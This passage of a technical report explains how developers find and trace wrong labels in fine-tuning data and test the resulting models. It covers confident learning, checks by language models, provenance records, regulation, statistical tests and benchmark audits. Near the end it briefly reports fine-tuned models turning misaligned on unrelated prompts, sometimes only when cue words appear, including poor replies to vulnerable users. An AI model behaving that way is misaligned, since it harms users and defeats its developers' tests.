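| No refund | 1 | 3 |

A ticket with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 would reach neither threshold, so the method would leave it out of the counts. The method then scales the counts up to cover such tickets, which gives an estimate of how often each kind of swap occurs.

Finally, the method ranks the suspects by margin, the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. C has a margin of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, G has −0.70 and D has −0.60. A reviewer working down the list would correct C and G, then find that D's label was right. The customer does want a refund, but the model misclassified the message because of its sarcasm.

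Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after flipping 20% of the labels. Between 67% and 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong (its precision), and it found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels (its recall). Real errors are harder to score, so for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, people checked 500 flagged images. They found a problem with 58%, including pictures that fitted several categories. In Amazon reviews, most of the labels ranked most likely to be wrong looked like real errors, but the list also included sarcastic one-star reviews such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people recognise.

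The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In the complaints dataset, the chance depends on the product. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the flipped labels are in every part. As with small-loss selection, the 20 correct labels would look suspicious, and if the developer let software "correct" them, all 100 labels could end up wrong.

### Loss and margin during training

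A model tends to learn shared patterns before it memorises individual errors, so the way it learns an example is also evidence about the label. The developer records the probability of each recorded label after every pass through the data. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two classes, the margin is twice the probability minus one. Three invented examples show the usual patterns:

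| Example | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Wrong label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.31 |

By the fourth pass the hard example and the wrong one have the same loss, about 0.11. After the second pass their losses were 0.80 and 2.53. Averaging the margin over all the passes keeps this early difference, which a developer who looked only at the finished model would miss. (Influence scores, which estimate how much each example contributed to a model's behaviour, can also rank suspects.)

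Northcutt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a million Amazon reviews, about 24% of which they estimated were mislabelled. Test accuracy fell from 86.3% after 20 passes to 84.4% after 50, as the classifier memorised wrong labels. When they removed the reviews they suspected were mislabelled before training, accuracy was about 90% after 50 passes. However, they had deliberately filled the dataset with reviews their methods had flagged, so some of this gain came from how they chose the data.

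Hard examples with correct labels are the main source of false alarms, and they are often the unusual cases a model most needs to see. Two studies show how poorly methods for finding wrong labels can perform in object detection, where a label is a box drawn around something in a picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that ranking labels by loss had moderate recall but very low precision. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025) found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

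Errors in written answers are also harder to detect from the loss, because it is averaged over every token. In a 300-token answer with a typical loss of 0.5 per token, a false number with a loss of 5 raises the average by only 0.015. An unusual name or an awkward style could easily raise it more. Many developers also fine-tune for only one or two passes over the data, which leaves few measurements to compare.

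### Checking answers with a language model

A developer can check written answers and answer keys by having a language model solve each item again and sending the mismatches to a person. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a simple check of this kind on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The researchers found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions among the problems where the answer from OpenAI's o3 differed from the key. They would have missed any wrong key that matched o3's answer.

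Zhu and Kang used a more thorough pipeline to remove correct answers from their set of wrong keys. Incomplete official keys affected 9% of the set. Such a key might give only 3 as the solution of x² = 9, which makes −3 look wrong. To address this, GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer, and then a program and a GPT-5 judge checked the supposedly wrong keys against the lists.

The researchers tested the judge's improved instructions on a fresh sample of 100 results, because instructions written to fix the mistakes in one sample will do well on that sample. They found no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. The judge could still have made almost 400 mistakes across the 12,769 problems they kept.

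A developer could use the same steps on an ordinary answer key, but mistakes by the solving model would matter more. When GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as correct, Zhu and Kang only lost a problem from their set, whereas in an ordinary check the same mistake could leave a wrong answer in the training data. The check would be safer if the solving model didn't see the recorded answer, which might sway it, and if a person settled every mismatch.

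Jin and Zhu gave their checking model more information by letting it test each BIRD query against the actual database. Their agent, which runs on o3, checks one aspect of the query at a time and writes a report for a human expert. It flagged 274 of the 498 items, and experts confirmed 228 of those. It also found 138 of the 161 errors that an earlier human audit had reported. Each item cost $0.44 on average. The experts then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database and found 12 errors that both the agent and the earlier audit had missed.

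Nahum and colleagues had four language models, each with four different prompts, judge whether one text was factually consistent with another, then combined the answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The combined answer differed from the recorded label on 17.5% to 39.4% of items, depending on the dataset, but experts found that only 6.2% to 21.2% of labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disagreements were real errors. The experts did not recheck items where the models agreed with the label, so nobody knows how many errors the vote missed.

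*Adjudicator* (2025) compares a single language model with a "council" of several on 1,000 items, half of which had wrong labels. The council did much better when it could consult a knowledge graph, a structured record of how things are related.

| Check | Data | Labels wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning (Northcutt and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 20% | 67–70% | 86–88% |
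| Vote of four models (Nahum and colleagues) | Four factual-consistency datasets | 6–21% | 28–62% | Unknown |
| Single model (*Adjudicator*) | 1,000 items | 50% | 66% | 38% |
| Council of models | Same items | 50% | 85% | 45% |
| Council with knowledge graph | Same items | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Agent with database access (Jin and Zhu) | BIRD test items | 53% | 83% | At most 87% |
| | Spider 2.0-Snow | 63% | 89% | At most 92% |

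The recall figures for Jin and Zhu's agent are upper limits because they count only the errors that somebody has found.

The council without the graph found only slightly more errors than the single model. The large gain came from the new information in the graph. The BIRD agent had a similar advantage because it could query the database. For written answers about visa rules, the equivalent would be to give the checking model the official rules.

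High precision is also much easier to reach when half the labels are wrong. Jin and Zhu's agent wrongly flagged up to 46 of the 235 correctly labelled BIRD items, or about 20%. If it performed equally well on 10,000 items with 5% of them mislabelled, it would find about 430 of the 500 errors but also flag some 1,900 correct labels. Its precision would fall to 19%, and the experts would spend most of their time on false alarms. Nahum and colleagues also tried automatically removing suspect examples or flipping their labels, which improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%, but this risks discarding correct labels on hard examples.

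### When the checker makes the same mistake

If a language model wrote the labels, another model used to check them may accept its errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

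Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, then 0.5% of false claims would be accepted by both. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, that share would rise to 5%.

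Using models from different families helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. In the example, the lower correlation would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 2.9% to 2.2%, which is still more than four times the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way.

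Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A developer can detect some errors that models share by asking them about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both "International students in Australia can join Medicare after a year" and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their text answers. The check can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false statement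 and rejects the true one.

People need to audit the labels a check did not flag to find out what it missed. Suppose software flags 1,500 of the 10,000 complaints, and reviewers check a random 300 of the other 8,500 and find no errors. The noise rate among the unflagged labels is then probably below 1%, or at most about 85 wrong labels. Those could still include all 80 flipped labels for the one product, so reviewers need to stratify this sample too.

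## What provenance records can and cannot show

An audit can show that a label is wrong, but not what caused the error or which other labels share the cause. To find out, a developer needs provenance records, which show where each example and its label came from and every change that people or programs have made since. If the records are good, a developer who confirms one error can list every other label from the same annotator, model or script. Otherwise, the developer may have to recheck the whole dataset.

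### What to record

The table gives a provenance record for one invented preference pair, in which a shop's customer asks about a refund.

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Support chats exported on 3 March 2026 | Check other examples from the same export |
| Annotator, or generating model and its version | Annotator 17 | Compare this person's labels with other people's |
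| Guideline version | Refund guideline 2.1 | Tell an annotator's mistake from a mistake in the instructions |
| Time of labelling | 12 March 2026, 14:05 | Find labels that predate a change of policy |
| Transformations | Conversion script 1.5, then removal of duplicates | List every record that a faulty script processed |
| Dataset hash | 9f2c41… | Confirm that a file is the one the model trained on |
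| Training runs | Run 48 | Identify every model that learned from the label |

If a language model wrote the label, the model's name alone may not show which version was used, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it. The record also needs to include the prompt, since a badly worded prompt can produce the same mistake thousands of times.

Guideline versions and dates help separate mistakes from labels that have gone out of date. If a shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 in June, an annotator's May answer giving the period as 30 days was correct at the time. The developer still has to replace every refund answer from before June.

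A log of transformations is most useful when the developer has also kept the original data. A developer can undo a column swap without the original data by swapping the columns back, but the script that reduced UltraFeedback's four scores to a single "chosen" mark discarded information that remains only in the original file.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character gives a different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. If the log of a training run includes the training file's hash, an investigator can confirm that they have the file the model trained on and not a later, corrected copy. Shuffling the rows also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any label is different. Hashing each record separately avoids this problem, because comparing the two lists of hashes shows which records changed.

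Published documentation is rarely this detailed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the model's data sources as the public internet, third parties, labelling services and contractors, users who had opted in, and data generated within the company. An outsider couldn't use that list to trace the model's answer of 48 to the incorrect answer key.

### Finding one bad batch among 32

Suppose a company trains a model on 32 batches of 1,000 preference pairs, and a script has swapped the chosen and rejected replies in batch 22. A test confirms that the trained model deals badly with customers whose orders have been cancelled. The company knows which batch each pair belongs to, but not which batch caused the problem.

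The developer can retrain the starting model without half of the suspect batches. If the fault disappears, the bad batch is one of those left out; otherwise, it is one of those still included. Each run halves the number of suspect batches.

| Run | Batches left out | Fault | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | Remains | 17–32 |
| 2 | 17–24 | Disappears | 17–24 |
| 3 | 17–20 | Remains | 21–24 |
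| 4 | 21–22 | Disappears | 21–22 |
| 5 | 21 | Remains | 22 |

Five runs are enough because 2⁵ = 32. A thousand batches would need ten.

To save time, a developer can do all five runs at once by writing the batch numbers in binary, with 00000 standing for batch 32. Run 1 leaves out every batch whose first digit is 1, run 2 every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. If batch 22 (10110) is causing the fault, the fault disappears in runs 1, 3 and 4, which are the positions of the 1s in its number. However, each run leaves out half the data, which may change the model in other ways.

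The search works only if the bad batch has a measurable effect. Batch 22 is 3.1% of the data. If its pairs covered the same subjects as all the others, a true preference of 0.9 would appear in the labels as 0.875, and the reward gap would fall from 2.20 to 1.95. Few tests could detect this change. But if nearly all the pairs about cancelled orders are in batch 22, the labels on that subject favour the better reply only about 10% of the time. The gap is then about −2.20, and the model learns to prefer the worse reply.

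Each verdict also has to be reliable. If each run gives the right verdict 90% of the time, all five verdicts are right only 59% of the time. Doing each run three times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 87% but takes 15 runs. Llama-2's scores varied widely with different random seeds, so unreliable verdicts are a real risk.

The search is also reliable only if a single batch is at fault. The script might have swapped labels in both batch 5 and batch 22, with either one enough to cause the fault. Run 1 leaves out batch 5 but keeps 22, so the fault remains. Run 2 leaves out 22 but restores 5, so the fault remains and the developer wrongly clears batches 17 to 24. The developer ends up blaming batch 32, which is sound. A sixth run without batch 32 would reveal the mistake, because the fault would still be there.

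Training only on half of the suspect batches avoids this problem, since the search then always narrows to one of the bad batches. The developer can correct that batch, retrain, and search again if the fault persists. But the fifth run would train on a single batch, which may be too little data to reproduce the fault. Neither approach works well when two batches are harmless separately but contradict each other, for instance because their annotators followed different guidelines.

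If someone has shuffled all 32,000 pairs together without keeping the batch numbers, halving doesn't work, because any random half contains about 500 of the swapped pairs. Leaving that half out weakens the fault but doesn't remove it. Rechecking every pair would take about 1,070 hours at two minutes each. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the model may narrow the search, but they are less certain than a batch number.

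With batch numbers, the developer might not need to retrain anything. Reading ten pairs from each batch would take under 11 hours, and a batch with nearly every preference reversed would stand out. Checking a log of script versions could be even quicker if a new version had processed only batch 22. Retraining is most useful for faults that reviewers can't recognise by reading the labels.

### Mistakes in the records

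Even leading developers make mistakes in their records. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had misstated the training data taken from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a model works out the rule connecting a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The card had said that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training set, but the company had used a reshuffled split that drew on both the public training set and the public test set.

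This mattered because the original chart showed scores on the public test set, and a model can score well by remembering puzzles it was trained on. Anthropic replaced the chart with one showing scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

The account of which data had gone into training was wrong, and Anthropic doesn't explain how that happened. Nothing suggests that any of the puzzles had wrong answers. A hash in the training log could have revealed the error, because the reshuffled file's hash would not have matched that of the public training set. Someone would still have needed the log of transformations to learn that the file included test puzzles.

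The same system card also shows how an accurate record can mislead. Anthropic tried to remove test questions from the training data with several filters. These deleted documents with at least five exact question-and-answer matches, documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test, and documents with canary strings, markers that test designers add so developers can filter out their tests. But rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers stayed in the data.

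In one answer, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave 237 as its final answer. That was the correct answer to the problem, so the model had probably memorised it. A log entry for a filter is evidence that the filter ran, but only a search of the remaining data can establish whether it worked.

Published datasets often have poor records too. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and licence error rates exceeded 50%. The audit didn't test whether labels were correct, but if publishers so often get the licence wrong, an investigator shouldn't assume that their notes on annotators and scripts are any better.

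### What documentation standards ask for

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed an influential format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, how they collected and labelled it, and how they will maintain it. The questions also cover errors and sources of noise, whether the creators kept the raw data, and whether they plan to correct labelling errors. But the format doesn't require an audit, so a creator who has never looked for errors can honestly report none. It also describes the dataset as a whole, so a developer would need separate records to trace a single label.

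A bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, presents some of the same information in a form that software can read. Companies already use these inventories to check whether they are running software with a known security flaw. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI systems. Ten of them describe datasets, including their hash, origin, creator, labelling steps and labelling tools, and the method used to generate any synthetic data.

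None of the ten elements measures label accuracy. The list has a field for statistical properties, but its examples are figures such as the mean and the variance. It also includes a version and a timestamp for each model but not for each dataset, so a changed hash may be the only sign that a publisher has corrected some labels. The elements are voluntary, and the working group cautions that an inventory does little for security until a company connects it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner can look up known flaws in public databases, but there seems to be no equivalent for wrong labels.

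Two common formats for these inventories have entries for datasets. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example that lists the training data as a separate component, which the model's entry refers to. A company with entries like these can look up every model that used a dataset it discovers is faulty. SPDX's *Dataset* profile covers how a publisher prepared a dataset, its characteristics and how to access it. To conform, the publisher must give each dataset one declared licence and one concluded licence, which is possible even for a dataset with every preference label reversed.

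The US National Security Agency, other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK give more detailed advice on keeping records in *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't quietly remove them. The person who makes a change should sign it digitally, and each lasting change should go in as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. The advice on signatures explicitly covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

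The guidance is mainly about attackers, but it also notes that outside suppliers can introduce inaccurate data by accident and that models built on a compromised model may inherit the damage. It tells developers to check "as much as possible" that data contain nothing malicious or inaccurate before accepting them. It sets no acceptable error rate or sample size, and it calls filtering bad data from large models' training sets a "best-effort endeavor".

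The guidance's advice on telling drift from an attack could mislead an investigator. It says that a gradual decline in a model's performance usually means its inputs have drifted away from the training data, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. But a faulty script can also cause an abrupt change, and one of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would happen overnight.

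### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. This class would normally include a model that a bank fine-tunes to assess loan applicants, but not a shop's refund assistant. Providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for managing data, including its origin and operations such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. They must also identify gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to deal with them. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

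The Act's main requirement on correctness is that datasets be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given what the system is meant to do. The Commission's original proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete" without qualification, which few real datasets could satisfy. The Commission's summary of the article still omits the qualification, but the summary has no legal force. Recital 67, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the requirement covers labels.

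The duty extends to validation and test data, so a provider can't meet it by cleaning only the training set.

The Act gives no number or method for judging "the best extent possible". A regulator might accept a noise rate of 5% from a provider who had audited the labels carefully, and object to the same rate from one who had never checked. BIRD's errors would be harder to defend, because Jin and Zhu's inexpensive checking agent found most of the known ones. Providers and courts have yet to test this.

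The EU has postponed the duty, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law moved the date for many systems to 2 December 2027. That date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing loan applicants. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

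Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, without which companies couldn't be sure how to demonstrate compliance. Those standards may eventually specify how thoroughly a provider must check labels.

### Accurate records of wrong labels

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't make a label true. Hosen knew exactly how the study-abroad answers had been produced, and many of them were still wrong. Signatures and hashes have the same limit. If a developer signs a dataset after a script has swapped its columns, the signature guarantees only that nobody has altered the swapped version since. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, a kind of signed metadata for media files, can help authenticate a file but can't alone settle whether its content is "true".

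Provenance does help a developer judge how likely a label is to be wrong, provided that someone has measured the error rate of its source. For example, suppose contractors wrote 90% of a dataset's labels and got 2% of them wrong, while a language model wrote the other 10% and got 30% wrong. The overall noise rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

The language model's labels account for 3.0 of those 4.8 points, so the developer could find up to 63% of the errors by rechecking a tenth of the dataset. But the 2% and 30% error rates have to come from an audit, and they may change when the contractors get a new guideline or the provider updates the model.

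## Testing the fine-tuned model

Checking labels and records won't catch every error in the training data, so a developer also has to test the fine-tuned model. Ordinary tests tend to miss the damage because they contain the same errors as the training data or report averages that hide the effects. A better test plan starts with reference answers that don't depend on the training labels.

### The reference set and the models to compare

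People who didn't label the training data should write the reference answers for the test set, working from primary sources such as the current refund policy or the official visa rules. If a language model wrote the training answers, the developer shouldn't use that model or a closely related one to write the reference answers. Two people should answer each question separately, then resolve any disagreements. The questions should come from real use, with extra ones for rare cases. The developer shouldn't use the test set to choose training settings, because a model chosen for its score on a test will tend to look better on that test than it is.

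The tuned model and the starting model answer the same questions, each with a prompt that suits it. A tuned model that beats the starting model can still have been harmed by label errors. The model that Zhu and Kang trained only on wrong answer keys beat its starting model on a first attempt, but scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys.

To measure how much the label errors harm the model, the developer needs to compare it with one trained on verified labels. Verified sets are usually small, and a model trained on 600 examples may do worse than one trained on 10,000, regardless of label quality. A fairer method is to train two models on the same 600 examples, one with the original labels and one with corrected ones. Zhu and Kang did this with BIRD and found a gap of 5.7 to 12.1 points. A gap of that size would be a strong reason to recheck the rest of the dataset.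 If there is no gap, the errors may be harmless, or 600 examples may be too few for the model to learn them.

### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose both models answer 1,000 reference questions:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model right | 879 | 30 |
| Starting model wrong | 12 | 79 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90.9% to 89.1%. If the developer treats these as two unrelated scores, the standard error of the difference is

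√(0.909 × 0.091/1,000 + 0.891 × 0.109/1,000) = 1.34 points.

The 1.8-point fall is only 1.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

But the models agree on 958 questions, which contain no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the other 42. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (30 − 12)²/42 = 7.7.

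If the models were equally good, a value this high would occur about 0.6% of the time. The same 1,000 questions now give fairly strong evidence that the tuned model is worse.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of the test that checks only for losses. It calculates the probability of getting at least 30 heads in 42 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.4%. They developed the test for compressed models, which use less memory and may be less accurate. Over about 25,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.79 points in one version of Llama-3.1 8B. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 60,000 times.

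Some answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, even when nobody has changed the model. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with different software and on different hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed in this way. That is 13 to 28 answers on a test of 1,000 questions, so ten newly wrong answers mean little until the developer has also counted the newly right ones.

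They also suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results never change when the model answers them repeatedly with some randomness. This works for testing compressed models, because compression mostly affects answers the model was unsure of. It would be a mistake when testing for label errors, because a systematic labelling error can reverse answers that the model always got right before fine-tuning.

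The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one refund question provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. When questions come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity within each group.

Someone should also read the 30 lost answers. If nine of them concern one product, the developer has probably found a damaged slice they hadn't defined in advance.

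### How many questions a slice needs

The number depends on how far accuracy falls. The table assumes that fine-tuning also changes 2% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right by chance, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The last column uses a stricter threshold, because testing 100 slices with no real fall in accuracy at the usual 5% level could produce up to five false alarms on average.

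| Fall in the slice's accuracy | Questions needed, one slice tested | Questions needed in each of 100 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points | 6 | 15 |
| 30 points | 25 | 65 |
| 10 points | 95 | 245 |
| 5 points | 240 | 630 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,600 |

A company with 100 products could therefore look for reversed answers with 1,500 questions, but would need 24,500 to detect a 10-point fall on any one product. Most companies can't afford that many expert answers. They have to reserve the larger tests for products where a moderate fall would do serious harm, and accept that they will detect only large failures in the others.

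Pooling all the slices can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose one product loses 12 of its 15 correct answers and gains none, while the other 99 products lose 30 and gain 30. The total of 42 losses and 30 gains could easily be chance. Kübler and colleagues' max drop test instead calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each slice, where b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, and takes the highest value, here 12/√12 = 3.5. It then simulates the whole test many times, using a coin toss to decide whether each changed answer is a loss or a gain, and counts how often any slice does as badly. The probability of 12 losses and no gains by chance is 1 in 4,096 for a single slice, or at most 2.4% across all 100.

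In an experiment with 17 model variants, one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B passed the pooled test with a drop of 0.11 points but failed the max drop test, with a probability of 1.4%. Because so many variants were tested, this failure could be a false alarm. A developer who gets such a result should write new questions for the suspect slice and test the model again on those.

### Confidence, repeated attempts and other subjects

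A calibration check compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. In the earlier two-class example with 20% of labels flipped at random, the model's confidence falls from 95% to 77%. On a held-out set with the same flips, calibration looks perfect, because 77% of the answers match the labels. On the reference set, 95% of the answers are right, so the model is underconfident by 18 points. For a product with 80% of its labels flipped, the model is also 77% confident, but only 5% of its answers are right. Averaging over all products would hide this overconfidence, so the developer should check calibration by slice too.

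For questions with checkable answers, several attempts can reveal a loss that one attempt misses. If c of n attempts are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers in eight attempts, the chance for four attempts is 1 − 15/70 = 79%. It is also worth listing the questions that the starting model solves at least once in eight attempts and the tuned model never does.

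Finally, the developer asks about subjects that the training data never mention. The 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used are a reasonable start. The starting model has to answer them too, because otherwise the developer could blame the new labels for a fault that was already there. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% for misalignment before it was trained on wrong answers, mostly because of a few narrow weaknesses such as its replies to vulnerable users.

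A model that gives no bad answers to 44 prompts could still have a bad-answer rate as high as 6.6% on similar prompts. Some of the prompts should imitate the format and wording of the training examples, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when prompts contained such cues.

### Errors in the tests themselves

A test's answer key can be wrong too. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a model is right on a share a of the sound questions and matches a share m of the wrong keys, its score is

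(1 − e)a + em.

With 10.5% of the test's answer keys wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 89.5%. A model that correctly answers only 95% of the questions with correct keys, but gives the wrong keyed answer on 90% of the rest, scores 94.5%.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, reports that 10.5% of the test labels are wrong. One published model scores 98.8% on this test set. Even if every label it missed was wrong, it would have reproduced 89% of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can repeat many of those labels from memory.

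Recent audits have found faults in many of the best-known benchmarks. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 programming tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead, but after auditing that set of programming tasks too, it retracted the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions in many fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to audit the answer keys of medical questions, without showing it how other models had answered.

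| Benchmark | Auditor | Faults found | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4% of 138 hard tasks | OpenAI stopped using it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | 1,143 of 2,500 items revised, 689 still uncertain | Scores rose 7–10 points on average |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 42% of problems | Scores rose, rankings broadly similar |
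| Medical questions | *From Small to Large* | 125 of 612 audited | Scores rose 2–3 points, order almost unchanged |
| BIRD | Jin and Zhu | 48 of a random 100 items | Ranks moved by up to 9 places out of 16 |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely, while Jin and Zhu drew their 100 items at random.

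Correcting BIRD changed which system looked best. Jin and Zhu retested 16 systems, and one called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first. CHESS had often included an instruction to ignore duplicates where the annotators had wrongly left it out. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%, and on two questions it had made the same omission as the annotators. Rankings on the original and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.32. With 100 questions and closely matched systems, a few answers can move a system several places, so the exact ranks matter less than the changes in score.

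Errors in a test's answer key can distort the comparison between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, even if they don't change how unrelated models rank. Unrelated models keep their order if they all lose about the same number of points to the errors. But a model fine-tuned on labels from the same source as the test gains points from the errors, while its starting model loses points.

An audit can also introduce its own bias. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks. On the three built from public material, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent model mistakes to the benchmark or its grading program. In one case, a program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of HLE, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after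 the researchers removed flawed questions and corrected the grading.

For four of the benchmarks, including HLE, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. This finds answer keys that wrongly mark the model's answers as incorrect, but not keys that contain the same errors as its answers, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. A developer who rechecks only a tuned model's failures will also miss keys of the second kind, and should recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct as well.

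Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the answers of 114 models to search for benchmark questions with wrong answer keys. Better models match the key more often on a hard question with a correct key, but usually less often on a question with a wrong one. For each question, the researchers fit one curve that assumes an ideal model would match the key and another that assumes it would not, then rank the questions by how much better the second curve fits. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 highest-ranked questions had wrong keys. The method can't find a wrong key that the best models agree with, and a judge with the same misconception would also miss it.

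The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the preference benchmark questions flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

A developer can look for learned errors by keeping a record of the wrong labels they correct, then counting how often the starting model and the tuned model each give those exact wrong answers. If the starting model gives 6 of 60 recorded wrong answers and the tuned model gives 41, fine-tuning has almost certainly taught the mistakes.

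### After release

Just before a release, a developer can test the new model on real conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's reply from recent conversations, has the new model write another, and counts each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur. After release, it repeats the count on real use to check the forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing any usage data. The method covers subjects in the proportions users ask about them, but someone still has to recognise a wrong answer.

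In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new model first. This limits the harm but is a poor way to find rare faults. The service in the earlier example answers 10,000 questions a day, and 1% of them are on a damaged subject. A trial with 1% of users would include about one such question a day.

Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first, but in August 2025 three infrastructure bugs still reached users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model and later affected 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations didn't detect the problem. Anthropic investigated after persistent user reports and fixed or reversed the changes in September.

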